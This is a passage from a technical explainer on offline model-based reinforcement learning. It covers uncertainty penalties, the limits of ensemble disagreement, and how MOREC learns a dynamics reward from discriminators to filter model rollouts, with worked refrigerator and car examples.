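Most of these methods rely on disagreement within an ensemble, which can be small even when every network is wrong. Suppose five networks predict 14.8, 14.9, 15.0, 15.1 and 15.2 when the right answer is 10. Their standard deviation is only 0.14, although their average error is 5. Networks with the same architecture and training data can easily share a mistake like this. In the car example, they could all learn the same wrong formula for the brake.

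On HalfCheetah, Kim and Sreenath found a correlation of only 0.31 between ensemble disagreement and rollout error. Their own distance score had a correlation of 0.94 with the error, though this may be partly because both rise as a rollout gets longer. *VIPO* reports that MOPO's uncertainty measure, the largest predicted spread, fell as the experimenters removed data, when it should have risen.

Training can make the problem worse. Maximising reward minus penalty favours actions that the model overrates and the penalty misses, so the policy tends to exploit errors that the networks share. The penalty still removes many other errors, but its accuracy on recorded data is weak evidence of its accuracy on the unusual state-action pairs that the policy will choose.

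The penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE depend on the state and action, not on which next state the model draws. A plausible next state and an impossible one drawn from the same state-action pair therefore get the same penalty. Better calibration would not change this. In-distribution imagination does consider the next state, but it tests how familiar the recent steps are, so an accurate prediction would fail if those steps were unfamiliar.

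### The cost of caution

Pessimism has a drawback even when the uncertainty estimate works properly, which Ni and colleagues illustrate with a two-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives nothing. The second gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. The logged data contain only the first arm, and the ensemble's disagreement was about ten times as large for the second.

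Some invented numbers show what a penalty does here. Suppose the networks' average estimates are 0.5 for the recorded option and 0.6 for the other, with disagreements of 0.02 and 0.2. The penalised values are

0.5 − 0.02λ and 0.6 − 0.2λ.

Once λ exceeds about 0.56, the agent always chooses the recorded option. If the other option really pays 90 per cent of the time, the agent collects about 50 over a hundred rounds when it could have collected 90. It never learns this because it never tries the other option.

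Ni and colleagues compare this with a Bayesian agent, which treats each member of the ensemble as a different game it might be playing. It has no penalty and remembers the rewards it has received. In training, it learns to try the unrecorded option for a few rounds and then settle on whichever option gives more reward. This agent earned slightly less than the cautious one when the unrecorded option was worse, because it used some rounds to test that option, but it earned clearly more when the option was better. Ni and colleagues later applied the same principle to the robot benchmarks.

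A pessimist can reply that mistakes in the game do little harm. A bad choice loses at most one point and the next round starts afresh, whereas a robot that falls or a patient who receives the wrong dose may not get another round. The Bayesian agent also gains its advantage by experimenting after deployment, which people use offline learning to avoid. An agent that had to fix its choice in advance could not gain this advantage, and the log contains no evidence that the second option is better. Pessimism does at least offer a guarantee, since Kidambi and colleagues prove that MOReL, with enough data and a perfect planner, does no worse than the behaviour policy already in use. No offline method can be guaranteed to find a good action that is missing from the log.

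The reply is persuasive where mistakes do serious harm, but it does not justify every penalty. On Hopper's medium-expert data, MOPO averaged 23.7, the plain loop averaged 56.0 with widely varying results, and copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* that such penalties improve safety but reduce generalisation. They remove the uncertainty penalty and draw imagined steps from different members of the ensemble, giving more weight to those consistent with the critic. Even so, their objective penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, so some of the caution remains.

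A policy trained with a moderate penalty can still go beyond the behaviour in the log. *MOPO* took a log of HalfCheetah running and replaced the reward with one for jumping while running. The best recorded run earned 1,809 under the new reward, the policy trained without the penalty reached 2,971, and the penalised policy reached 4,017. The penalty helped because the model was accurate enough in some places beyond the recorded behaviour and the policy could avoid the others. How large the penalty should be depends on how wrong the model is where there are no data, which cannot be measured from the log.

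## What a dynamics reward is

A dynamics reward scores the whole transition, including the next state, unlike the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE. It can therefore give different scores to two candidate next states that follow from the same state and action, and a method can keep the more realistic one. Luo and colleagues base their method, MOREC, on such a score, which they derive by swapping the roles of the policy and the environment.

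### The environment as the agent

Normally an agent observes a state and chooses an action, and the environment responds with the next state. In the swapped problem, the environment is the agent. It chooses the next state, and the behaviour policy responds with the next action.

| | Ordinary problem | Swapped problem |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | the pair (s, a) |
| Action | a | the next state, s′ |
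| What chooses the action | the policy | the dynamics |
| What responds | the dynamics | the behaviour policy |
| Reward | task reward | dynamics reward |

For a refrigerator at 3 °C with a power of 1.35, the state in the swapped problem is (3, 1.35). With the door shut, the real refrigerator's "action" is 1.89.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that an expert's recorded behaviour maximises. Researchers usually apply it to a policy, such as a skilled driver's, but Luo and colleagues apply it to the dynamics. They treat the real environment as the expert, because its transitions are always correct, and the log as the record of its behaviour.

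A dynamics reward is a function rᴰ(s, a, s′) on which no other model can beat the real environment. If P* is the true dynamics and P is any other model, then at each state and action

E₍s′ ∼ P*₎ [ rᴰ(s, a, s′) ] ≥ E₍s′ ∼ P₎ [ rᴰ(s, a, s′) ],

in words, the real next states score at least as well on average as the other model's. A dynamics model is reward-consistent if every trajectory it generates maximises the dynamics reward learned from the data.

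The dynamics reward does not depend on the task. If the owner of the refrigerator changes the target from −1 °C to 4 °C, the task rewards change but the dynamics rewards stay the same. A transition in which a robot falls on its head should receive a high dynamics reward if a real robot would fall that way.

Reward consistency is also weaker than accuracy when the environment is random. From the same state and action, the refrigerator reaches 1.89 °C if the door stays closed and 2.61 °C if it opens. Both outcomes must have the same, highest score. If 1.89 scored higher, a model that always predicted 1.89 would score higher than the real refrigerator, which contradicts the definition. But because the scores are equal, a model in which the door never opens also reaches the maximum. A reward-consistent model can therefore produce only possible transitions and still get their frequencies wrong.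 This matters less for the benchmark robots, whose simulated physics is deterministic.

### The argument in five premises

The case for MOREC rests on five claims:

1. The correct score for a transition is the same whichever policy gathered the data.
2. A learner can recover that score from the recorded transitions.
3. The learned score stays reliable further from the data than the dynamics model does.
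4. Choosing next states by their score makes rollouts more accurate.
5. More accurate rollouts lead to better policies.

The last three are mainly matters for experiment, but reasoning alone can go a long way with the first two.

### One score for every policy

The first premise is close to true by definition. A refrigerator obeys the same physics under every controller, so a transition that is real under one is real under all. The simplest dynamics reward that Luo and colleagues mention gives 1 to every true transition and 0 to every false one. It satisfies the definition and does not depend on any policy, but it is no help in learning the dynamics because writing it down requires already knowing them.

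A score of 0 for every transition also satisfies the definition, since the real environment then ties with every other model. This score does not distinguish true transitions from false ones, so the definition alone is not enough to pick out a useful score. Luo and colleagues also require recorded transitions to outscore those of a competing model by as wide a margin as possible, which rules out the constant score.

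The correct score and the true dynamics are both the same for every policy, so this property gives the score no advantage over an ordinary dynamics model. The learned approximations of both depend on the training data. A dynamics model trained on one driver's log may fail for another driver, and a score trained on the same log may fail in the same way.

The premise also requires the state to include everything that affects the next state, and the refrigerator's state leaves out the door. If the door stays open long enough, the behaviour policy settles at about 1.6 °C with a power of about 1.07. In its log, this temperature and power usually mean the door is open, so the next reading is usually 1.6 °C again. Another controller might hold the refrigerator at 1.6 °C with the door shut and only occasionally raise the power to 1.07. In that controller's log, the next reading after this temperature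 and power would usually be 0.8 °C. Both outcomes are possible under both controllers, so the score of 1 or 0 still works, but a score that reflected how likely each outcome was would depend on which controller gathered the data.

### Two environments with the same log

The second premise faces a harder objection. Suppose both brake formulas from the earlier car example describe real cars. The ordinary car's next speed is v − b, and the strange car's next speed is b. A driver who always brakes by half the current speed produces the same log in both cars, but if the driver releases the brake (b = 0) at 20 m/s, only the strange car stops.

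A training procedure learns a score from a log, a network design and some random numbers. If these are the same for both cars, the learned score is also the same. A correct score would rank the transition (20, 0, 20) above (20, 0, 0) for the ordinary car and below it for the strange car, so the learned score must be wrong about at least one of the cars.

Better optimisation would not help, because the training objective is the same for both cars. Luo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their training approaches the best possible value of this objective, but the objective compares real and generated next states only at recorded state–action pairs. The log contains no case of a released brake at 20 m/s, so training never directly tests the score there.

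*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (2022) describes the same problem more generally. When a single policy gathers all the data, its actions carry information about the state, and a model can fit the log by inferring the state from the action. In the car's log, the speed is always twice the braking, so v − b always equals b. The paper proposes training the model to fit the data that adversarial policies would collect, which it approximates from the recorded data and the current model. This could put more weight on the few records that distinguish the two cars, but such records exist only if the driver sometimes deviated from the usual braking.

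The objection applies to every method that learns from a log, including maximum likelihood. It shows that the second premise needs an assumption about what real environments are like, not that a learned score will usually be wrong. Most cars are ordinary, so a learner that favours the ordinary rule will usually be right, but that preference can't come from the data.

### What regularity and smoothness can add

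One such assumption is regularity, meaning that the same simple relations hold throughout the environment. A score can use these relations without working out the exact next state. For example, if a robot's state includes its body's position, 2 m, and speed, 3 m/s, then 0.05 seconds later the body will be near 2.15 m, almost regardless of what the motors do. A score that had learned this relation from recordings of walking could be used to reject a next position of 3 m, even in the middle of an unfamiliar jump. The relation can hold in two environments whose motors work differently, so the example of the two cars does not contradict this assumption.

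This regularity is probably the best reason to expect a dynamics reward to work outside the data. But a dynamics model could learn the same relation, so regularity gives no reason to expect the reward to generalise further than the model.

The other assumption is smoothness, that similar transitions should have similar scores. The dynamics reward is computed from the output of a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell recorded transitions from generated ones. Luo and colleagues encourage smoothness by adding a gradient penalty to the discriminator's training, which discourages its output from changing too steeply. As Xu and colleagues explain, the penalty favours 1-Lipschitz functions, whose outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs.

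Smoothness mainly constrains the scores of transitions close to the data. A discriminator's output lies between 0 and 1, so the 1-Lipschitz condition places no limit on transitions more than one unit away from the log. Closeness to the data can also favour the wrong transition. In the car's log, the nearest recorded transition to (20, 0, 20) is about 14.1 m/s away, and the nearest to (20, 0, 0) is about 11.5 m/s away, so a score based only on distance would prefer (20, 0, 0), the strange car's behaviour.

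The designer must also choose how much to restrict the discriminator. Xu and colleagues point out that a discriminator that could output only constants would find no difference between any two datasets, however different their returns. A very flexible one can overfit a small sample. When they trained policies to imitate an expert, moderate gradient penalties, with weights such as 0.1 or 1, worked better than no penalty or a weight of 10. Their theory of generalisation concerns how well a result from a finite sample holds for more data of the same kind, but offline reinforcement learning also needs the score to hold for data from a new policy.

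Luo and colleagues cite earlier work on rewards that stay valid when the dynamics change. The policy takes the place of the dynamics in the swapped problem, so such a reward would stay valid when the policy changes, which is what MOREC needs. But the earlier results rely on assumptions, such as that the true reward depends only on the state. MOREC cannot use that assumption, because the state in the swapped problem is the pair (s, a), and a reward that depended only on this pair would give every candidate next state the same score. Luo and colleagues prove that their training converges, but not that the resulting score is correct outside the data. For that they rely on regularisation and experiments.

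### Values and corrected task rewards

Other researchers have also tried to improve on plain likelihood, but with different aims. The value-equivalent models that Wei and colleagues review only need to predict next states with the right value. Suppose a robot is about to land on its left foot, in a state worth 80. Such a model may predict that it lands on its right foot, if that state is also worth 80. A correct dynamics reward would give this prediction a low score because it is false.

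Wei and colleagues note that value equivalence keeps a small network from using its capacity on details that don't affect the return. A dynamics reward, by contrast, can penalize an error that makes no difference to the policy, so it does not resolve the objective mismatch. But it remains valid when the task changes, while value equivalence may not, because two states of equal value under one task may have very different values under another.

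Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier much like MOREC's, but they use its output to correct the task reward. If C is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a transition is real, the policy receives roughly

log r(s, a) + log [ C / (1 − C) ].

The second term estimates the log ratio of the transition's probability in the real environment to its probability in the model. It is 0 when C is 0.5 and about −2.2 when C is 0.1. The policy therefore learns to avoid transitions that look unrealistic. In MOREC, the score affects which next state enters the rollout but does not change the task reward.

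Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the full version of their objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real return, for any model and any policy. MOREC has no such guarantee. The proof requires the true ratio of the two probabilities, so the classifier must be optimal. Recorded data cannot guarantee this for actions that were never recorded. Their algorithm occasionally gathers new transitions from the real environment, which an offline learner cannot do.

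They also train the model on the same objective as the policy, so the best model is optimistic by design. In a random environment, it multiplies each trajectory's probability by its return and then rescales. If two trajectories are equally likely and have returns of 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of a quarter and three quarters. The corrected reward keeps the lower bound valid despite this optimism. The dynamics reward contains no task return, so it does not reward a model for giving lucky outcomes extra probability.

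An offline version comes from Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, a different group from the one that developed MOREC. Their corrected reward is

log r(s, a) + α log [ P*(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) ] + β log [ π(a | s) / π_c(a | s) ],

where π is the policy in training and π_c is the policy that supplied the data. Two classifiers estimate the two ratios, and α and β set their weights. On model-generated data, the α term on average penalises state–action pairs where the model is inaccurate. On recorded data, the β term rewards the policy for departing from the behaviour policy, to offset the pull of the old data.

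The transition classifier in *SAMBO-RL* compares recorded transitions with transitions from rollouts. These can differ in their states and actions as well as in their next states, so a low output might mean only that the situation is unfamiliar. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this by comparing real and generated next states for the same state and action, as does MOREC. Both kinds of corrected reward use the logarithm of the task reward, so the task reward must be positive. The refrigerator's rewards are never above 0, so they would first need shifting.

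### Adversarial model learning

The dynamics reward comes directly from adversarial model learning, in which a simulator generates transitions and a discriminator learns to tell them from recorded ones. The simulator then learns to produce transitions that the discriminator classifies as real. This method comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to imitate an expert in the same way.

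Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, used it to simulate the customers of Taobao, a large online shop. They wanted to improve the search engine's policy, so the customers were the engine's environment. They treated each customer as an agent whose state included the engine's latest action and who could buy something, turn the page or leave. Nobody knew what reward real customers were maximising, so the discriminator's output served as the reward for the simulated ones.

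The simulator learned from hundreds of millions of customer records. A search policy trained in it earned over 2 per cent more revenue in the real shop than a conventional supervised approach. But Shi and colleagues found that the simulator matched the real shop better when the new policy resembled the old one. Even with such a large log, adversarial training did not remove model exploitation. A powerful learning algorithm could easily do well in the simulator and badly in the shop, so they limited the size of the search engine's actions.

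Xu and colleagues later explained part of why such simulators work. In their bound for one-step fitting, the model term grows with the square of the effective horizon. For a model trained adversarially, they prove that a policy's value in the model differs from its real value by at most

2√2 R √ε_m / (1 − γ) + 2√2 R √ε_π / (1 − γ)².

R and ε_π mean the same as in the earlier bound, but here the model error ε_m measures the difference between the transitions that the data-collecting policy produces over whole runs in the model and those it produces in the real environment. This error includes any drift of a rollout into states that real runs never reach. One-step fitting misses this drift because every prediction starts from a recorded state.

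With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε_m = 0.0001, the model term is about 2.8, compared with 141 in the bound for one-step fitting. The difference shows how much less the horizon matters once the model matches the whole distribution of transitions. It does not mean that adversarial training is fifty times better, because the two bounds measure model error differently.

The policy term is the same in both bounds, so although adversarial training can reduce compounding error under the old policy, the theory gives no extra guarantee when a new policy behaves differently. Xu and colleagues trained models on 20 recorded runs in each of three environments. The adversarial models gave more accurate values in all three, but the experiments evaluated only the policy that had collected the data.

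Luo and colleagues say that MOREC also keeps compounding error small. The proof does not directly apply to MOREC, because it requires the discriminator to compare transitions from whole runs. MOREC's training generates a single step from each recorded state–action pair, so real and generated transitions can differ only in their next states. This is closer to one-step fitting.

The adversarial models from MOREC's training also predicted poorly. Their root mean square error averaged 1.34 on four Walker2d data sets, against 0.53 for models fitted by maximum likelihood. Luo and colleagues attribute this to untuned settings and one-step rollouts. They therefore discard the adversarial models and keep the discriminators, whereas earlier methods kept the adversarial model as the end product. In MOREC, a separate ensemble fitted by maximum likelihood proposes the next states, and the discriminators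 score them. Luo and colleagues argue that the ensemble and the discriminators complement each other, because supervised fitting uses all the data and purely adversarial training can miss rare patterns.

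## How MOREC learns the dynamics reward and filters rollouts

MOREC first trains a series of discriminators on the logged data and combines them into a dynamics reward. It then uses that reward to choose the next state at every step of the rollouts used to train the policy.

### Training the discriminators

The first stage trains a discriminator D against an adversarial model P, which generates a next state for each recorded state and action. Luo and colleagues use the objective

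ℓ(D, P) = E₍recorded s, a, s′₎ [ log D(s, a, s′) ] + E₍recorded s, a; s′ from P₎ [ log(1 − D(s, a, s′)) ].

Training the discriminator raises ℓ by increasing its outputs for recorded transitions and decreasing them for generated ones. The adversary affects only the second term of ℓ, so training it lowers ℓ by making it generate next states that receive high discriminator outputs.

Suppose the refrigerator is at 3 °C with a power of 1.35, the recorded next reading is 1.89 °C, and the adversary generates 2.4 °C. If the discriminator outputs 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second, these two transitions contribute log 0.8 + log 0.7, or about −0.58. If the adversary then generates a reading for which the discriminator outputs 0.6, the total drops to about −1.14, and the discriminator must learn a new way to distinguish the two.

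Each iteration of the training has four steps.

1. The adversary generates a next state for each recorded state–action pair in a batch.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises ℓ, with the recorded transitions as positive examples and the generated ones as negative examples.
3. Each generated transition earns a reward of −log(1 − D), and the adversary shifts towards next states with higher rewards.
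4. Every ten iterations, the program stores a copy of the discriminator.

Step 3 trains the adversarial model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy from its previous version. The adversarial model is the policy, and each episode lasts one step, in which the model outputs a next state and receives the reward. Luo and colleagues note that the usual training for generative adversarial networks would also work. They chose reinforcement learning because it also applies to the multi-step problems studied in most work on inverse reinforcement learning.

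Training lasts 5,000 iterations, with 20,000 transitions in each PPO batch and five rounds of updates for each network per iteration. The discriminator's learning rate is 0.001, about three times the adversary's.

With the gradient penalty included, Luo and colleagues print the discriminator's full objective as

ℓ(D, P) + η ‖∇_D ℓ(D, P)‖²,

with η at 0.75 for HalfCheetah in NeoRL and 0.5 everywhere else. Taken literally, this formula has two problems. The discriminator maximises ℓ, so adding the extra term would encourage large gradients, and a penalty would have to be subtracted. The formula also measures the gradient with respect to the discriminator itself. The usual smoothness penalty measures it with respect to the discriminator's inputs. The README of Polixir's *MOREC*, the official code repository, offers the trained rewards for download but only promises the code that trained them,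 so it does not settle which penalty the experiments used.

### What happens when the adversary succeeds

Against a fixed adversary, the best discriminator has a simple form. If a next state makes up a fraction p of the recorded outcomes of some state and action, and a fraction q of the generated ones, the best output is

D = p / (p + q).

Suppose that in the refrigerator's log, 80 per cent of the readings that follow 3 °C and a power of 1.35 are 1.89 °C (door shut) and 20 per cent are 2.61 °C (door open), while the adversary generates each half the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62, for the first reading and 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, for the second. The adversary earns rewards of 0.96 and 0.34, so it generates 1.89 °C more often. This continues until its frequencies match the recorded ones. At that point the output is ½ for both readings, and both have a reward of

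−log(1 − ½) = log 2 ≈ 0.693.

The two possible outcomes now have equal scores, as the definition of a dynamics reward requires. But every transition that the perfect adversary produces also scores 0.693, so the discriminator can no longer distinguish real transitions from generated ones.

The objective ℓ is then 2 log ½, or about −1.386. A discriminator that outputs ½ for every transition, true or false, achieves the same value whatever the adversary does, and no discriminator can do better against its strongest adversary. Requiring a wide margin between recorded and generated transitions therefore rules out a constant score only while the adversary still makes mistakes. At the optimum, this useless constant discriminator achieves the same value as a useful one that outputs ½ for real next states and less for false ones.

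MOREC's training stopped well short of this point. The adversarial models still predicted poorly, so the discriminators still had differences to detect. But the discriminators finished training on cruder errors than many they later have to detect, because the ensemble's proposals near the data are closer to the truth than the adversarial models' were.

### Averaging over earlier discriminators

A discriminator trained this way can lose the ability to detect the crude errors its adversary made in early iterations. As the adversary improves, those errors disappear from the training batches, and the weights that detected them adjust to the subtler errors that remain.

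Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) demonstrated this for a reward that scores policies in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. They trained a HalfCheetah policy by adversarial imitation and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They scored the data from a second policy, which had learned from scratch with the true reward and so had passed through every level of skill. Early discriminators were better at distinguishing the poor data from the expert's. Late discriminators failed to do so and gave some of the poor data higher rewards than the good data.

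Their remedy was to keep the old discriminators and average them. MOREC adopts it, with the formula

r(s, a, s′) = −log(1 − average of D over the stored discriminators).

The table illustrates the effect with invented outputs for three possible next readings when the current reading is 3 °C and the door is shut. The true next reading is 1.89 °C.

| Discriminator | 1.89 °C (true) | 2.1 °C | 5 °C |
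|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Late | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Reward from the average | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The late discriminator alone would give 5 °C a higher score than the true reading. The average ranks all three readings correctly, because the early discriminator still gives the crude error a low score and the later ones lower the score of the subtle error.

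Luo, Cao and Yu tested their averaged reward in environments with altered gravity, measuring how often it agreed with the true reward about whether an update had improved a policy. Agreement was 91 to 94 per cent on four robots, compared with 26 to 70 per cent for plain adversarial imitation. Their method also removed information about the dynamics from the discriminator's input, so the improvement was not due to averaging alone. They varied the number of stored discriminators separately and found that more generally worked better. In MOREC, the averaged score also filtered the refrigerator model's predictions more accurately than the last discriminator alone.

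This works only if the average includes discriminators from different stages of training. Luo, Cao and Yu saved one every five iterations over a 500-iteration run, so their set covered the whole run. MOREC's benchmark training produces 500 discriminator copies but keeps at most 40, and Luo and colleagues do not specify which. If they keep the latest 40, all of them come from the last 400 of the 5,000 iterations. For the refrigerator, they store a copy at every iteration and keep up to 200.

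There is also a discrepancy in how the paper prints the reward. The formula above is its equation for the dynamics reward, but the output line of the learning algorithm gives

r = −log(1 − average of log(1 − D)).

Since log(1 − D) is always negative, the quantity inside the outer logarithm is always greater than 1, and the reward is always negative. The reward also falls as D rises, from about −0.53 when every discriminator outputs 0.5 to about −1.19 when they all output 0.9. This version would rank transitions backwards, and none could reach the minimum score of 0.6 that MOREC requires during rollouts, so the first formula is evidently the intended one.

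The misprint looks like a mixture of that formula and the one from 2022, which averages the rewards, −log(1 − D), instead of the outputs. If one discriminator outputs 0.999 and another 0.001, averaging the outputs gives a reward of 0.69, while averaging the rewards gives 3.45. A single very confident discriminator can therefore dominate an average of rewards. In MOREC's formula, with 40 discriminators, any one of them can change the average output by at most 1/40.

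### What the convergence proof covers

Luo and colleagues prove that this training converges when both networks are replaced by tables, with a separate entry for every combination of state, action and next state. Let f(D) be the value of ℓ when the adversary does its best against D. After T iterations, the average of all the discriminators satisfies

f(average D) ≥ max f − 3 G_D √(|S|²|A| / T) − 3 G_P √(|S||A| / T),

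where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G_D and G_P are limits on the size of the two gradients. (In the preprint of October 2023, Luo and colleagues had 3/2 in place of 3.)

The proof treats training as two separate learners. ℓ is concave in D for a fixed adversary and linear in P for a fixed discriminator. By a standard theorem for such functions, a learner that follows the gradient for T rounds does almost as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Adding the two learners' shortfalls gives the bound. The result applies to the average of the discriminators, not the last one, which is the theoretical reason for storing an ensemble.

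Halving the shortfall takes four times as many iterations, as does keeping the first term constant when the number of states doubles. The limit on the gradients is also restrictive, because the slope of log D is 1/D, which grows without bound as D approaches 0.

A more important limitation is the one that the two cars illustrated: the objective covers only recorded state–action pairs. For a table, the gradient for one entry is

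p(s, a, s′) / D(s, a, s′) − p(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) / (1 − D(s, a, s′)),

where p stands for frequencies in the log. If the log does not contain the pair (s, a), both terms are 0 and the entry never moves from its starting value. If every entry starts at ½, every next state for that pair keeps a reward of 0.693, however absurd it is. The guarantee still holds, because f ignores these entries.

For a recorded state-action pair with a next state that never followed it in the log, only the second term remains, and it can only lower the score. If the scores are stored in a table, nothing raises a false next state's score again once the adversary has generated that state and training has lowered its score. In a neural network, later training can raise it again because the scores depend on shared weights. Those shared weights are also the only way that training on recorded pairs can affect the scores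 of unrecorded ones.

Luo and colleagues extend the proof to a simple case of sharing, in which the discriminator and the model are weighted sums of d fixed features. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), regardless of the number of states, and the weights learned from recorded transitions apply to all others. The proof requires the recorded transitions to vary enough to affect every combination of weights. The accuracy of the scores on other transitions depends on whether the features capture relations that hold there too. Neither proof covers the discriminators in the benchmark experiments, which are neural networks with four hidden layers.

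The MOREC paper also suggests saving memory by using a training method whose last discriminator has a similar guarantee, so that only that discriminator needs to be stored. But the guarantee concerns f, and a discriminator that outputs ½ for everything maximises f. Such a method could therefore keep its guarantee and still lose the information that the earlier discriminators preserve.

### Filtering a rollout

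The second stage uses the learned dynamics reward in the standard loop. Each rollout still starts from a recorded state, but each step now works as follows.

1. The current policy chooses an action.
2. Each of the five dynamics models draws two next states from its predicted distribution, which gives ten candidates.
3. The stored discriminators score each candidate.
4. The program chooses one candidate at random, with a probability that depends on its score.
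5. If the chosen candidate's score is below 0.6, the rollout stops. Otherwise the candidate becomes the current state, up to a maximum of 100 steps.

The probabilities in step 4 come from the softmax function,

probability of candidate i = exp(rᵢ / κ) / sum over all candidates of exp(rⱼ / κ),

where κ is a temperature. Suppose, for brevity, that there are three candidates with rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponents are 7, 6 and 4, and the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Each extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a candidate's odds by about 2.7. A temperature of 0 means always taking the candidate with the highest reward.

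Luo and colleagues tried only these two temperatures. They chose 0 for 15 of the 21 benchmark data sets when they combined MOREC with MOPO, and for 14 when they combined it with MOBILE. This makes sense for the robots, whose physics is deterministic. In the refrigerator, always taking the candidate with the highest score could be harmful. If the discriminators score the shut-door reading just 0.01 above the open-door reading, MOREC always picks the shut door at a temperature of 0 when both are among the candidates, but at 0.1 it does so only 52 per cent of the time when they are the only two.

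The minimum score of 0.6 corresponds to an average discriminator output of about 0.45. Luo and colleagues chose this threshold from a plot for Walker2d's medium-replay data and used it for every benchmark task. To make the plot, they ran a policy inside the dynamics model and compared each predicted next state with the true one from the simulator, which an offline learner does not have. The mean absolute error was consistently above 1.0 when the score was 0.6 or less.

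The threshold is also only slightly below 0.693, the reward for a discriminator output of ½. A rollout therefore stops only when the discriminators, on average, rate the transition as more likely false than true. Where they have learned nothing and output about ½, the rollout continues.

The cut-off makes much longer rollouts practical. MOREC raises the horizon from 1 or 5 steps to 100 and runs fewer rollouts per round of training to limit computation. Many rollouts may end before that. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of falling below the threshold, about 37 per cent of rollouts would reach the hundredth step. With a 5 per cent chance, fewer than 1 per cent would.

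### Choosing only among the candidates

Filtering can do no better than the best candidate available. Suppose the state is a single number and each candidate's error is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single candidate misses the true state by about 0.80 on average. Using a perfect score to pick the best of ten reduces the average miss to about a seventh of that.

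The benefit is smaller for a robot because each candidate is a whole state, and the filter must accept or reject all of its coordinates together. One candidate may have the best knee angle and another the best speed, but the filter cannot combine them. HalfCheetah's state in D4RL has 17 coordinates. If their errors are independent, the average miss per coordinate drops only from 0.80 to about 0.58, even if the candidates are scored perfectly.

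When the models make the same mistake, the benefit nearly disappears. In the earlier example, five networks predicted values between 14.8 and 15.2 when the correct value was 10. Choosing the best of these reduces the error only from 5 to 4.8. Only the cut-off then protects against the error, and it works only if the discriminators give 14.8 a low score.

For the same reason, filtering helps most where the models disagree and at least one of them is nearly right, so it works well with an ensemble. A penalty discourages the policy from states and actions where the models disagree, whereas MOREC uses the dynamics reward to choose among the models' predictions.

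### Penalties, settings and costs

MOREC changes only how the model generates rollouts, so it can be added to most model-based methods. Luo and colleagues tested two versions, MOREC-MOPO and MOREC-MOBILE, which keep the uncertainty penalties of MOPO and MOBILE, each multiplied by a coefficient β. The filter selects the next state from the ten candidates, and the penalty, which is the same for all ten, lowers the reward used to train the policy.

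The settings show that MOREC still needed these penalties. In MOREC-MOPO, β ranges from 0.1 for Walker2d's high-level NeoRL data to 20 for Hopper's medium and high levels. In MOREC-MOBILE, it ranges from 0.01 to 7.5. β was tuned for each data set by starting from the default, where there was one, and trying multiples of it, for example between 0.1 and 4 for MOREC-MOPO on D4RL. The paper does not describe a way to choose β or the temperature from the logged data alone.

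MOREC adds a modest amount of computation to policy training. On HalfCheetah's medium data, an epoch took 16.3 seconds with MOREC-MOPO and 14.5 seconds with MOPO at the same settings, an increase of about 12 per cent, or an hour and a half over 3,000 epochs. These timings exclude the earlier training of the discriminators, in which the adversary generates at least 100 million transitions (5,000 iterations of 20,000). The 40 discriminators take up about 37 megabytes, but Luo and colleagues warn that memory could become a problem for tasks with many state and action dimensions.

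### Retraining the model on the score

Filtering can only choose among the candidates the dynamics model proposes, so Luo and colleagues also tried improving the model itself. They tested this on the refrigerator with a variant called MOREC-MU, for "model update". A dynamics model first learns from the log by maximum likelihood. The current policy then runs in the model, the discriminators score every transition, and PPO adjusts the model's parameters to increase the total dynamics reward. The variant uses one model instead of an ensemble so that every rollout comes from the model PPO is updating.

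In the first test, the researchers fixed a policy that behaved differently from the one in the log and updated the model under it for 60 rounds with PPO. In the second, they trained the policy and the model together for 50 cycles. Each cycle had five rounds of updates that improved the policy's task reward inside the current model, then five that improved the model's dynamics reward under the current policy. This let the model adapt to each new policy without new data. The resulting policy controlled the temperature slightly better than one trained with filtering.

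MOREC-MU can move the model to predictions that none of the original networks would have proposed, which also makes errors in the dynamics reward more dangerous. The filter chooses among ten candidates that models trained on real data consider likely, whereas PPO can search far more widely. As in the earlier calculation for untried actions, the more options a search covers, the larger the error it is likely to select. If the discriminators overrate an impossible reading, the model can learn to produce it.

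Maximising a total over many steps adds another risk, because learned scores are likely to be higher in some regions than in others, even if the real transition scores highest at every state. Suppose the three steps of the true path score 0.65, 0.60 and 0.60, a total of 1.85. If a false first step scores 0.60 but leads to a region where the next two transitions score 0.69 each, that path totals 1.98. Maximising the total would then train the model to make the false prediction, although the discriminators correctly scored that step lower. The filter avoids this by comparing candidates one step at a time, and the adversary's one-step training avoided it too.

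Luo and colleagues report no experiments with MOREC-MU on the robots, where the state has more dimensions and the discriminators can be wrong in more ways.

### World models trained against recorded outcomes

Reinforcement learning can also improve a dynamics model without a learned score if the correct next state is known. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for dynamics models (also called world models) that predict text or video. Each model is first trained by maximum likelihood. It then generates several predictions for the same recorded state and action, and a fixed rule scores each prediction by comparing it with the recorded next state. An update makes the predictions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

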